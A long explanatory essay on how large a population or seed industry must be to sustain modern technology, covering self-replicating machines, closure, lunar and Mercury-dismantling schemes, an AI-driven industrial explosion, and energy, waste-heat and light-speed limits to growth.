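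The political scientist Henry Farrell (2010), in *The Tasmania Effect*, suggested that imperfect copying is another reason tools depend on a large population. One reader thought fewer than a thousand people would be enough, by analogy with the science departments of a small university, while another thought a decent car industry alone takes at least tens of millions. The first estimate is surely much too low, because a university department can teach people how an engine works but buys its steel and instruments from outside.

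The Australian economist John Quiggin, in *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation*, took up the question in July 2025 because of falling birth rates. On projections that he cites, the world's population might fall to one billion around the year 2400. He gives two reasons for thinking this would be enough:

- *The rich countries of the twentieth century.* The members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, produced nearly everything a modern economy required apart from some raw materials. Their combined population did not reach a billion until 1980.
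- *The United States today.* Trade is equal to only about 20 per cent of the country's output. Quiggin takes its population as 400 million, adds 100 million people abroad to make its imports, and another 100 million to supply those people. The total is 600 million.

The first argument is the better one, since those countries really did run an industrial economy. But it was the economy of the time, and nobody in 1980 could have made a current phone. The argument about the United States depends on treating imports as if their importance matched their price. ASML's machines are a tiny part of world trade, but no American company can replace them. The extra 100 million people would have to be the right ones, spread over thousands of specialised firms that now rely on customers elsewhere as well. (The United States in fact has about 340 million people, which would lower the total.)

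The Soviet Union, which had about 290 million people by its end, provides rough evidence. It built reactors, airliners and spacecraft with relatively little help from the West, but it lagged by years in chips and copied many Western designs. Central planning and Western export controls also held it back, so it isn't clear how much a larger population would have helped.

All of these figures are estimates, and no one has measured the minimum by isolating an industrial society to see what it loses. A smaller population might also keep its technology but be poorer. The economist Tyler Cowen guessed on Marginal Revolution that a world of one billion people, mostly from rich countries, would be about 15 per cent poorer per person than the world of 2010. I think a billion people are quite likely to be enough to maintain something close to present technology and a million are almost certainly too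 few, but there is little evidence about populations between those figures.

### Maintaining and inventing

Stross asked only about keeping existing technology. Inventing more is a different task, with different evidence. *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* separates two effects of a large population, which has more inventors and is less likely to lose a skill by chance. According to *Complexity and technological evolution*, the experiment with arrowheads and nets is evidence about whether groups maintain a complex technology, not about whether technology becomes more complex.

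A society that stopped inventing could release some of its experts for other work. ASML spends about 15 per cent of its revenue on research and development, mostly to develop better machines. But letting all the researchers go would be risky, because suppliers close, materials change, and machines fail in unforeseen ways, so maintaining a technology sometimes means redesigning it. A stable population of a billion might manage that and still make progress, though slowly, because steady progress has so far required ever more research.

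### What could shrink the support base

The most dependable way to need fewer experts is to make a simpler product. In 2021 an American student, Sam Zeloof, made a chip with about 1,200 transistors in his family's garage. Each main processor in the supercomputer El Capitan has 146 billion, about 120 million times as many. Zeloof's circuits were large enough that he did not need ASML's machines or Zeiss's mirrors. He depended on far fewer experts as a result, but he still bought his silicon and chemicals, and much of his equipment was second-hand.

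General-purpose machines can replace many specialised ones. A computer-controlled milling machine can cut thousands of different parts with different programs, and the same model of microprocessor can run a lift or a washing machine. A small society could make one kind of each instead of hundreds. Its output would be lower, because a machine designed for a single part usually makes that part faster and more cheaply. General-purpose machines also tend to be complicated, and the milling machine needs its own microprocessor.

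Written instructions would help if a small group could learn skills from them when needed. One of Farrell's readers argued that every technology was first built without a manual, so people with manuals should be able to build it again. Others replied that the first builders were surrounded by experts in related fields and could buy nearly all their parts. Quiggin, who joined the discussion, thought that working from manuals would at best preserve a fixed set of tools.

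Records of a manufacturing process can leave out something essential, as American weapons engineers found when they tried to resume production of Fogbank, a secret material used in nuclear warheads that their predecessors had stopped making around 1989. They had records of the process and built a new plant, but the material had faults. After years of work, they discovered that the old process had relied on an impurity in one ingredient, which modern purification removed. The original makers had not known that the impurity mattered. The engineers eventually succeeded, which suggests that records are very useful to a society that still has chemists, laboratories and time, but they would be much less useful to a few hundred people who had lost all three.

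Automation is the most direct way to reduce the number of people needed, but its effect on the minimum population depends on which jobs it replaces. Robots that drive trucks could free millions of workers, but the number of specialised fields would stay the same or rise, because somebody has to understand the robots. To lower the minimum, machines would also have to take over the small fields, including the design and repair of other machines. A reader commenting on Quiggin's essay expects AI and robots to make most human labour unnecessary. If software could hold the knowledge of many specialists, the personbyte would no longer limit what a small group could do. But that software would run on leading-edge chips, which have one of the largest support bases of any product.

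An industry can also employ fewer people without using less equipment. TSMC's factories are already highly automated, and robots carry the silicon from one machine to the next. In 2023 the company used about 25 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, an average of roughly 37,000 watts per employee, or 16 times the world's average power use per person. If it replaced half of its staff with more robots, the figure per employee would at least double, while the factories, mines and power stations would be as large as before. A small group could own such an industry without depending on a large society only if the machines could also make and replace one another. That depends on the industry's closure, which is the share of its own parts, materials, energy and instructions that it can supply.

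## Growing a large industry from a small self-copying one

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself.

### A description that the machine follows and then copies

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the record of a NASA summer study, describes sceptics' two main objections to self-copying machines. One was that machines can only make things simpler than themselves, since a factory can make cars but no number of cars can make a factory. The other was that a machine would need a complete description of itself to make a copy, and since the description would be part of the machine, it would have to contain a description of the description, and so on without end.

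Von Neumann avoided the endless series by having the machine use its description twice. His machine has three main parts:

- a *constructor*, which builds whatever a description specifies
- a *copier*, which duplicates a description without interpreting it
- a *description* of the constructor and the copier, stored on a tape

The constructor follows the tape and builds a second constructor and a second copier. The copier then duplicates the tape, and the original machine puts the duplicate into the new machine and switches the new machine on. The tape doesn't have to describe itself, because the copier can duplicate it without interpreting it. The new machine is as complex as the old one, which also answers the first objection.

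Von Neumann proved that self-copying works for an imaginary machine on an endless grid of squares, each in one of 29 states. He described a physical version only informally, as a machine surrounded by spare parts that it picks up, identifies and joins together.

Living cells use the same scheme. A cell's ribosomes follow instructions from its DNA to build proteins, and some of those proteins copy the DNA, whatever it encodes. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a study of how a civilization might spread between galaxies, gives the mass of the common bacterium *E. coli* as 5 × 10^-16 kilograms. In ideal conditions it divides about every 20 minutes. At that rate, one bacterium would multiply into a tonne after 61 doublings, or about 20 hours, if the food lasted. A one-gram acorn can grow into a tree of several tonnes. Cells therefore prove that a small thing can multiply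 into a very large one, but not that people can build a machine that does the same with steel and silicon.

### Closure and the missing 1 per cent

Von Neumann's physical machine was given ready-made parts. That makes copying too easy, because a robot could "copy itself" by putting a fuse into an otherwise complete robot. For an industry that starts from raw materials, the difficult part is closure, which means meeting its own needs. Freitas and Gilbreath distinguish closure of matter, energy and information, the last of which means that the system can direct its own work. A completely closed industry still takes in rock and sunlight, but its own machines collect them.

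The seed of such an industry is the smallest set of equipment from which it could grow. A seed might be large because the machines that make its parts contain parts of their own, some of them new kinds. Suppose the designers begin with a list of 1,000 kinds of part. If each kind adds half a new kind on average, the list grows by 500, then 250, then 125, and so on, and ends at 2,000. If each adds 0.9 of a new kind, it ends at 10,000. If each adds one or more, the list never ends and closure is impossible.

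The list of machines needed must be finite, because the world's existing machines, with people running them, already make all the world's machines. But Freitas and Gilbreath wrote that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown, and no one has measured it since.

Almost complete closure is much less useful than it sounds. If an industry can make a share c of its own mass, each tonne of new machinery needs 1 − c tonnes from outside, so a tonne of imports supports 1/(1 − c) tonnes of growth. Suppose that outside suppliers can send 10 tonnes a year and that machines last 20 years:

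| Closure by mass | Most machinery it can build in a year | Largest size it can maintain |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 tonnes | 2,000 tonnes |
| 96% | 250 tonnes | 5,000 tonnes |
| 99% | 1,000 tonnes | 20,000 tonnes |
| 99.9% | 10,000 tonnes | 200,000 tonnes |

The shortage would not be obvious at first. A 100-tonne factory that can make 99 per cent of its own parts by mass needs only one tonne of imports to double, but its twentieth doubling would need about 520,000 tonnes of imports. An industry that lacks 1 per cent of its parts can therefore grow only as fast as its suppliers do. If the missing parts are computer chips, it still depends on the thousands of firms that help make them.

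Early studies of manufacturing in space estimated that factories that did not copy themselves could reach 90 to 96 per cent closure. Engineers called the remaining parts "vitamin parts". These included microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make.

### How fast an industry can double

Even with complete closure, an industry needs energy to build its copies. Suppose that making a kilogram of machinery takes e joules, from mining to final assembly, and that each kilogram of existing machinery supplies p watts for that work. An industry of mass M then has pM watts available and can build pM/e kilograms per second:

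dM/dt = (p/e) M.

This is exponential growth at the rate p/e, so

doubling time = ln 2 × e/p.

If e is 100 million joules per kilogram and p is 10 watts per kilogram, the machinery takes e/p = 10^7 seconds, or 116 days, to collect the energy needed to build its own mass. Multiplying by ln 2 (about 0.69) gives a doubling time of 80 days. This is shorter than 116 days because new machinery starts collecting energy as soon as it is finished. If the new machines sat idle until the whole copy was complete, doubling would take the full 116 days.

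Only power that goes into building counts towards p. If the industry used half its power for repairs or for making goods for its owners, the doubling time would be twice as long. A solar panel in a sunny place takes roughly a year to generate as much energy as it took to make, so a stock of panels powering its own growth could not double in less than about eight months, even if building the factories took no energy.

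The formula gives a minimum, because machines also have to wait for parts, transport and each other. An industry with plenty of energy may grow much more slowly than the formula allows.

### Factories on the Moon

In 1980, the NASA study team designed a factory that would land on the Moon as a 100-tonne seed and spread outwards in a disc. Robots would pave the ground with melted rock and dig up soil around the edge. The factory would separate the soil into useful elements, cast and machine parts, and assemble them under a roof of solar cells.

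Freitas and Zachary (1981) give the seed a nominal power of 1.7 million watts and an output of 100 tonnes a year, enough for one copy. That is 17 watts per kilogram of seed and about 540 million joules per kilogram of output. These figures are loose because estimates of the power ranged from 0.47 to 11.5 million watts. The mass and the one-year copying time were also trial values, which the designers chose partly to match earlier studies and the rockets they expected NASA to have.

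The paper claims that output could reach 4 billion tonnes a year after 18 years, roughly what all human industry then produced. This depends on every machine helping to build the next copy, so that each part of that copy begins work early. If each factory spent a year building one copy alone, output after 18 years would be 13 million tonnes, about 300 times less. Both calculations assume the same machines, so the difference comes entirely from how well the machines can work together.

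The team tested one part of closure numerically by comparing the elements in lunar soil with those a factory would need. American industry used 84 elements, some of them extremely rare on the Moon. Extracting enough of all 84 would mean processing 2,984 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of machinery, and the team thought such a factory would take 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself. A factory designed around 18 elements would need only 45 kilograms of soil. Nearly all of the soil was needed for the last 10 per cent of closure, since 2 to 14 kilograms were enough for the first 90 per cent in every case they compared.

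These results are good evidence that designers could solve the materials problem by avoiding rare elements, but they don't show that the factory could make all its own parts. Proving that would take a list of every screw, spring and chip in the seed, which the team did not compile. Freitas and Gilbreath conclude that complete closure is achievable in principle but that importing 5 to 10 per cent of the mass might well be cheaper.

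A later proposal, by Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, starts with even less. It would land machines that could not copy themselves and let them build up to full closure over six generations. The first set weighs 7.7 tonnes and includes excavators, chemical plants, a metal refinery, 3D printers and three humanoid robots that people on Earth would operate remotely. The second generation would be cruder, with poor alloys and two and a half times the weight for the same work. Later generations would improve, with the third making 90 per cent of its electronics and the sixth making all of them.

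In the model, landing 12 tonnes over about 20 years produces an industry of 156 tonnes with 60 robots. Landing 41 tonnes and manufacturing faster produces as much as 40,000 tonnes, with 100,000 robots. The first set of machines would use 64,000 watts of electricity to make 4 kilograms of parts an hour, or 58 million joules per kilogram, not counting the heat that some of them would get directly from concentrated sunlight. The energy formula therefore allows the set to double in 56 days. The main scenarios allow two years for each generation, because the second generation is heavier, the Sun does not always shine and the robots need time to assemble everything.

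The results depend heavily on the assumptions. Reducing the time in sunlight from 70 to 40 per cent cuts the final growth more than tenfold. The main scenarios also have each printer making half a kilogram of parts an hour, whereas commercial printers at the time made 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms. At the commercial rate, a generation could take ten years, though casting parts in moulds would be quicker.

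In the plan by Metzger and colleagues, electronics make up only about 5 per cent of the first set's mass. But if they were never made on the Moon, closure would remain incomplete, and the mass launched from Earth would have to grow exponentially along with the industry. The plan therefore requires robots to build lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, by the fifth generation.

This is the weakest part of the proposal. The percentages for electronics are targets that the researchers put into the model, and the model cannot show whether robots would meet them. On Earth, ASML needs a whole network of suppliers to build its chipmaking machines. The lunar chips could be much simpler than those ASML's customers make, but they would still have to be good enough to run the next generation of robots. The researchers call their assessment very rough and leave out the cost of developing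 the technology and operating it from Earth. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) adds a crewed lunar outpost to the plan and estimates that the two together would take less than 30 per cent of the combined civil space budgets of the International Space Station's partner countries.

### Taking Mercury apart

The preprint of Armstrong and Sandberg's study assumes that people can build a fully self-copying industry and asks how much it could do. They want to power the launch of a vast number of probes with a Dyson swarm of solar collectors, and they get the material by dismantling Mercury. The plan is a loop:

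1. Machines build one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
2. A tenth of the panels' energy goes into throwing material off the planet, which takes about 9 million joules per kilogram. The rest goes into mining and processing, or is lost.
3. Half of the material becomes solar collectors. Making them and putting them into orbit takes five years.
4. The collectors turn a third of the sunlight they catch into useful energy and beam it back to Mercury.
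5. The machines use this extra energy to lift more material, and the loop repeats.

Sunlight at Mercury's distance delivers about 9,200 watts per square metre, so the first square kilometre of panels supplies 3 billion watts. A tenth of that power can lift 34 kilograms per second, or 5.4 million tonnes in five years. Half of this material, at 3.9 kilograms per square metre, makes about 680 square kilometres of collectors. Each square kilometre of panels therefore leads to hundreds more, which each lead to hundreds more in turn.

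On these assumptions, the available power eventually doubles about every eight months. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that dismantling Mercury would take 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass removed in the last four years. Starting with one square metre of panels instead of a square kilometre would add only 13 or 14 years, because a millionfold increase takes about 20 doublings.

Processing time, not energy, limits the speed of growth in this plan. Each kilogram of collector requires about 180 million joules and supplies about 780 watts, so by the formula the swarm could double in two days, but each batch takes five years to process. Nobody has designed the factories that would do the processing, so the five years are a guess, and the 31 years depend heavily on it.

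### Heat, power delivery and untested closure

The essay *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* argues that the plan's machines would melt. If the Sun's entire output reached Mercury and turned into heat, the surface would have to be about 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away. No known material stays solid above roughly 4,000 kelvin.

Keeping the surface cooler means using less power. Taking all of Mercury apart against its own gravity requires 1.8 × 10^30 joules. The essay assumes that every joule of lifting also releases a joule of heat on the planet, which leads to these times if the planet's surface area stayed the same:

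| Surface temperature | What happens near it | Heat Mercury can radiate (watts) | Time to lift the planet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | Most rock is still solid | 4 × 10^18 | 14,000 years |
| 2,000 K | Rock and iron melt | 7 × 10^19 | 850 years |
| 3,000 K | Rock and iron boil | 3 × 10^20 | 170 years |
| 4,000 K | The most heat-resistant materials melt | 1 × 10^21 | 53 years |

These times are low estimates. In the original plan only a tenth of the energy lifts material, and if the other nine-tenths all became heat on Mercury, each time would be nine times longer. Processing the material in orbit would keep some of that heat off the planet. The objection still seems to rule out the figure of 31 years, but not dismantling Mercury over a few thousand years.

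Another critic argued that the plan needs more power than anyone could deliver to Mercury. Mirrors and lenses cannot heat anything above the temperature of the Sun's surface, because heat would then flow from a cooler object to a hotter one without any work. Mirrors could therefore deliver at most about 5 × 10^21 watts over the whole planet, but the plan calls for some 10^24 watts near the end.

Sandberg replied that the collectors would first convert sunlight into electricity or microwaves, losing some of the energy as heat far from Mercury, so the plan does not depend on focusing sunlight. He is right about this, since solar panels can already power an electric arc hotter than the Sun's surface. But his reply only explains how the energy could reach Mercury, and the planet would still have to get rid of the heat.

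Sandberg accepts that waste heat could slow the work down, and he now prefers a different design. Its collectors would be much thinner and need far less material, which machines could mine from large asteroids instead of Mercury. Iron foil a thousandth of a millimetre thick, covering a full sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, would weigh about 3.3 × 10^20 kilograms, a seventh of the mass of the asteroid belt. Machines spread over many asteroids would also shed heat more easily. The foil would need supports and equipment to convert the sunlight, so the real mass would be higher, but this is a much better plan than the original.

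Armstrong and Sandberg's plan still relies on complete closure. They assume people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature and to automate any task they can perform. They cite the 1980 lunar factory as an early design that later engineers should be able to surpass. Sandberg says his main difficulty is working out how many of each kind of machine to build at each moment, rather than energy or heat. This is also a closure problem, because an industry that can make all its parts will still stall if it makes too few of one of them.

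### An industrial explosion on Earth

Researchers have recently applied the same idea to the existing economy, which already has nearly everything it needs except machines that can replace its workers. Hadshar and Davidson (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, written for the research group Forethought, describe how advanced AI might start such growth in three stages:

- *AI directs human workers.* Physical output might rise tenfold within a few years.
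- *Robots replace the workers.* Robots and their factories might copy themselves about once a year at first.
- *Very small machines do the building.* Doubling might eventually take days or weeks.

Some critics think these estimates are too cautious. One reader asked why the growth of living things should set an upper limit on the speed of machines, since evolution need not have found the fastest possible design. David Manheim objected to the assumption about workers' productivity, arguing that if the best workers are many times better than the average, AI that brought everyone up to their level could raise output much further. The reader's point is fair, but living things at least show that their doubling times are possible, and no one has that kind of evidence for a faster machine.

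The yearly doubling has better support from economic data. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) assumes that AI can do any work people can, at a competitive cost, and asks how fast an economy without human labour could grow. Binder uses the United States government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, together with data on their equipment and buildings.

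A one-product economy shows how the method works. Suppose that making a tonne of goods each year uses up half a tonne of goods and requires 0.6 tonnes of equipment, a tenth of which wears out annually. After replacing the inputs and the worn-out equipment, the economy has 0.44 tonnes left. If it continuously turns all of this into new equipment, its capacity grows at a rate of 0.44/0.6, or 73 per cent a year, and doubles in about 11 months. The real calculation involves finding the mix of products that lets all the industries grow together, using a method that von Neumann also devised.

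With the real tables, Binder finds that output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included. Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and there would be no workers for extra factories. An automated economy that reinvested half of its output would double every 20 months. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the shortest doubling time, bringing it closer to two years.

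Growth would start more slowly than this. In Binder's model of the transition, overall production at first takes several years to double, because few autonomous robots exist and the machine tools for making more are scarce. Electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again.

The same rule applies to missing labour as to missing parts. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more people. The 20-fold figure is 1/(1 − c) with c equal to 95 per cent. It assumes that workers can learn the remaining task, which might not be true of designing mirrors for ASML. After the 20-fold growth, the number of people would again limit output unless someone had automated the last task.

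Input-output tables also measure everything in dollars, so a cheap but irreplaceable part looks unimportant. The calculation also starts with hundreds of existing industries. It is reasonable evidence that a whole automated economy could double every year or two, but not that a small group could start one from a few shipping containers.

### What machines can make of themselves today

The number of robots is rising quickly, but not because robots are copying themselves. Epoch AI's *how fast could robot production scale up* gives these estimates for 2025:

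| Type of robot | Number made | Doubling time of production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arm | 570,000 | 8 years |

If production of humanoid robots kept doubling every six months, it would reach 16 million a year by 2030. Epoch AI warns that the current growth rate starts from a tiny base, and considers the trends for more established types of robot more reliable. Demand in wartime and similar emergencies has made production grow 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast as before. At those rates, production of four-legged robots would double in about 5 to 8 months. But the study assumes throughout that human engineers, managers and workers run the factories. A robot maker can double its output quickly because it buys motors, chips and steel from a much larger economy that isn't doubling.

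Robots have long helped make other robots. Freitas and Zachary describe the Japanese company FANUC's plan, announced in 1980, for a factory where robots would make robots with only 100 people supervising. The company built the factory, and its robots still assemble robots there. FANUC also employs thousands of people and buys many of its parts from other companies.

On a smaller scale, hobbyists can build RepRap, a 3D printer that prints many of its own plastic parts. In early versions, these made up roughly half of the parts, not counting nuts and bolts. The owner has to buy the motors, electronics and metal rods and assemble the machine.

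Judging by the NASA study's milestones, current technology is still far from a seed. The first milestone was a system that could copy itself from finished parts and subassemblies. A later one would start with standard materials such as metal bars, and another with raw materials alone. Experimenters have met the first milestone only with very simple machines in specially prepared surroundings. No industrial machine has met it without human help, and none is close to starting from raw materials. AI could supply some of the missing information closure by running the machines, although keeping all the copies under control would then be a problem. It could not supply the missing bearings and chips without machines that can make them.

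### The size of the finished industry

If engineers achieved complete closure, the size of the seed would matter little in the long run. An industry that began with one tonne instead of 100 would need fewer than seven extra doublings to catch up, which would take less than seven years at one doubling a year. A small group could then direct an enormous industry without depending on a large society.

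The finished industry would still be enormous. The lunar seed covers a disc 120 metres across. At the same ratio of area to output, a factory making 4 billion tonnes a year would cover about 450,000 square kilometres of the Moon, roughly the area of Sweden, and would use 7 × 10^13 watts, more than three times the power humanity uses now. The whole factory would count towards its owners' physical scale, so they would no longer be small agents, even if there were only ten of them. With self-copying, a small start doesn't limit what people can eventually build, but the finished industry takes as much material and energy as it would otherwise. Growth around the Sun would have to stop once it used the Sun's entire output.

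## Limits set by energy supply, waste heat and the speed of light

The Sun gives out about 20 trillion times the power that humanity uses now. If that use grew by a steady 2 per cent a year, it would equal the Sun's entire output in about 1,530 years.

### How long steady growth can last

If power starts at P₀ and grows steadily at rate r, it reaches P₀e^(rt) after t years. Setting this equal to a ceiling Pmax and solving for t gives

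t = ln(Pmax/P₀) / r.

With humanity's present 1.9 × 10^13 watts as P₀, growth would reach three ceilings after these times:

| Ceiling | Power (watts) | Multiple of present power | Years at 1% | Years at 2% | Years at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat release of 1 watt per square metre of the Earth's surface | 5.1 × 10^14 | 27 | 330 | 165 | 110 |
| Sunlight that the Earth absorbs | 1.2 × 10^17 | 6,300 | 880 | 440 | 290 |
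| The Sun's output | 3.8 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^13 | 3,060 | 1,530 | 1,020 |

The time needed to reach a ceiling grows only with the logarithm of its height, so the height matters much less than the growth rate. At 2 per cent annual growth, a ceiling a thousand times as high adds only ln(1,000)/0.02, or about 345 years. Halving the growth rate doubles the total time needed to reach the ceiling.

Under steady percentage growth, even a large error in the limit makes only a modest difference to when it is reached. Dutil and Dumas (2007), in *Sustainability*, chose 1 watt per square metre as their first limit, but mistakenly multiplied it by the area of the Earth's disc instead of its whole surface, which is four times as large. They found that 2 per cent growth would reach the limit within a century. Using the whole surface adds about 70 years.

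Enormous stocks of fuel also run out quickly if energy use grows steadily. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, estimate that fusing all the deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) in the oceans would release 1.6 × 10^31 joules. That would last 25 billion years at the present rate of energy use, but only about 1,000 years if use grew by 2 per cent a year. By then the Earth's surface would have to reach about 4,200 kelvin to radiate away the heat, so growth would have to stop long before the fuel ran out.

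Growth need not be steady. At the average rate between 3200 BCE and 1 CE, we would take 5,000 years to reach even the lowest ceiling in the table. But a civilization that stays around one star for a million years has to grow very slowly on average. Growth of 0.003 per cent a year from our present power use would reach the Sun's output in that time.

### Waste heat on Earth

Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, including the energy that does useful work. A car's motion heats its brakes and the air, and a lamp's light heats the walls that absorb it. Products such as steel store a little energy. A more efficient machine can do more with each joule, but that joule still becomes heat.

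The Earth can lose this heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to be warmer to radiate more. The power that a surface radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use this rule in a simple climate model. If the Earth absorbs 238 watts of sunlight per square metre and people add Q watts, the average surface temperature is

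T = 288 × (1 + Q/238)^(1/4) kelvin.

Humanity now releases about 0.04 watts of heat per square metre, which by this formula warms the planet by about a hundredth of a degree. Releasing 1 watt per square metre would warm it by 0.3 degrees. The formula leaves out some effects that add to warming, such as the extra water vapour in warmer air. For a release of 1.2 watts per square metre, it gives 0.36 degrees, whereas a detailed simulation gave 0.44 to 0.54 degrees for industrial regions that released that much.

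Balbi and Lingam consider two dangerous amounts of warming. Ecological models suggest that a rapid rise of 6 degrees might cause a worldwide collapse of biodiversity. At about 42 degrees, water vapour would reach the upper atmosphere in large amounts and the planet would begin to lose its water to space. That loss would be slow, but the average surface temperature would already be 57 °C. Their model gives these times:

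| Warming | Waste heat needed (watts per square metre) | Years at 1%, from 1800 | Years at 1%, from 2025 | Years at 2%, from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 degrees | 20 | 960 | 630 | 315 |
| 42 degrees | 170 | 1,180 | 840 | 420 |

"Waste Heat and Habitability" concludes that waste heat could make a planet like the Earth uninhabitable after roughly 1,000 years of 1 per cent annual growth in energy use. Less than 1,000 years would remain for the Earth, because the count starts with industrial growth, around 1800, and power use has grown faster than 1 per cent a year since then. Cutting waste heat to a tenth for the same energy use would add 230 years at 1 per cent growth.

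Balbi and Lingam also calculate that a civilization confined to its planet could not get beyond K = 0.85 to 0.9 without making the planet uninhabitable. This limit looks much too low, because K = 0.9 is 10^15 watts, or 2 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, which is about the present forcing from fossil carbon dioxide. They seem to have expressed the tolerable extra heat in multiples of the sunlight reaching the Earth, then treated those numbers as watts per square metre. Correcting the units raises the limit to about K = 1.2. The two amounts of warming in the table correspond to K = 1.0 and 1.1.

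### Why a cold radiator must be large

In space, people could spread their waste heat over radiators much larger than a planet. Gurses gives the net power that a spherical radiator of radius R can lose to the sky:

P = 4πR²σ(T⁴ − T₀⁴).

Here σ is 5.67 × 10^-8 watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power, and T₀ is the sky's temperature, 2.725 kelvin. The formula subtracts T₀⁴ because the radiator also absorbs faint radiation from the sky. At 300 kelvin, each square metre loses about 460 watts. At 150 kelvin, it loses a sixteenth as much, so the radiator needs 16 times the area to shed the same power.

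A civilization might still want a cold radiator, because releasing heat at 3 kelvin instead of 300 would lower the thermal floor 100-fold. But to release 10^26 watts, the radiator's radius would have to grow from 1.3 × 10^11 metres, a little less than the distance from the Earth to the Sun, to 2.3 × 10^15 metres, about a quarter of a light year. Its area would be about 300 million times as large. As with reversible computing, people could do more with the same power only by increasing their physical scale in another way.

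A radiator of fixed size must get hotter to lose more heat. One with the Earth's area, at the Earth's distance from the Sun, would run at 769 kelvin, hot enough to melt lead, if it had to lose 10^19 watts as well as the sunlight it absorbed. Energy use growing at 2 per cent a year would reach 10^19 watts in about 660 years.

Waste heat would not prevent people from using the Sun's whole output. A spherical radiator emitting that much heat at 300 kelvin would have a radius of 2.6 × 10^11 metres, slightly larger than that of Mars's orbit.

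### Sunlight, shade and moving industry

Solar panels add much less heat than fuel does. Sunlight that falls on a dark roof becomes heat anyway, and panels on the roof let people use some of the energy first. Panels warm the planet only if they absorb sunlight that would otherwise go back into space.

Solar power adds little heat if the panels replace surfaces that were already dark, or if they are very efficient. Suppose that panels reflect 10 per cent of the sunlight and turn 20 per cent into electricity. If the ground they cover also reflected 10 per cent, they add no heat overall. If it reflected 30 per cent, the panels absorb an extra 20 per cent of the sunlight, so each joule of electricity adds a joule of heat. A nuclear power station adds about three joules of heat for each joule of electricity.

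Perfect solar panels covering the whole Earth and reflecting nothing would collect about 1.7 × 10^17 watts. They would also warm the planet by about 27 degrees, according to Balbi and Lingam's model. Collecting sunlight in space and beaming the power down would increase the supply, but Pueyo (2018) points out in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* that this would also add heat to the Earth, as fusion would.

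People could offset waste heat by shading the planet, either with reflective particles in the air or with screens in space. They would have to block one watt of the sunlight that the Earth now absorbs for each watt of waste heat. If energy use grew by 2 per cent a year, they would have to block all of that sunlight after 440 years, and plants would suffer from the lack of light well before then.

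The other solution is to move the most energy-intensive industry to places where nobody lives, such as the lifeless planets or structures in open space that Balbi and Lingam suggest. Waste heat would then limit how much power people could use on Earth, but not how much they could use in total.

### The speed of light

Once people used all of the Sun's output, they could increase their power by settling around other stars. Assume that they use all the starlight within a sphere of radius R and that the average density of stars is the same everywhere. Power is then proportional to R³. To make it grow at rate r, the frontier has to move so that

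3 × (dR/dt)/R = r, which means dR/dt = rR/3.

The farther out the frontier is, the faster it has to move. With 2 per cent annual growth, it would move at 2.7 per cent of the speed of light four light years out, roughly the distance to the nearest star. It would reach the speed of light at 150 light years (3/0.02). At the star density Nachtrieb and Smith assume, the stars within that distance emit about 50,000 times the Sun's output. Growing from the Sun's output to that level would take only about another 550 years.

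Growth could continue after this, but its percentage rate would fall. If the frontier moves at a constant speed v, the settled volume grows roughly with the cube of time, and its growth rate is 3v/R, where R is the radius of the settled region. Even at the speed of light, growth would fall to 1 per cent a year once the radius reached 300 light years. It would slow further once the frontier passed the top and bottom of the galaxy's disc, where there are few stars. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) extends the idea to other galaxies. It assumes that each newly settled galaxy launches craft towards all the galaxies within range, and that the frontier expands at a constant speed below that of light. Growth is again at most polynomial, meaning no faster than a fixed power of time.

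A real frontier would be slower than its ships. In the simplest case in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019), a probe travels a distance d at speed v and settlers then take a time T to build the next one, so the average speed is

d / (d/v + T).

If ships fly ten light years at a tenth of the speed of light, each trip takes 100 years. If the settlers then need 400 years to launch the next ship, the frontier advances at 2 per cent of the speed of light. Expansion at that speed could not support 2 per cent annual growth beyond a radius of three light years, which is less than the distance to the nearest star.

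The engineer Colin McInnes called the sphere at which the frontier reaches light speed the "light cage". According to *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011), McInnes calculated in 2002 that 1 per cent growth would reach this limit after about 8,000 years, at a radius of 300 light years. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate the same radius but a time of only 4,360 years. The times differ because McInnes starts with an Earth-sized sphere and keeps the population density constant, as if people could fill space as densely as they fill the planet. Nachtrieb and Smith count only starlight, which is much scarcer, so people would have to expand through space sooner.

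If the frontier could move at only 1 per cent of the speed of light, McInnes's cage would shrink from 300 light years to three, but the time to reach it would fall only from about 8,000 years to 6,700. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search* (2018) uses recent population growth rates of 0.87 to 1.23 per cent and finds a limit at 70 to 100 parsecs, or about 230 to 330 light years.

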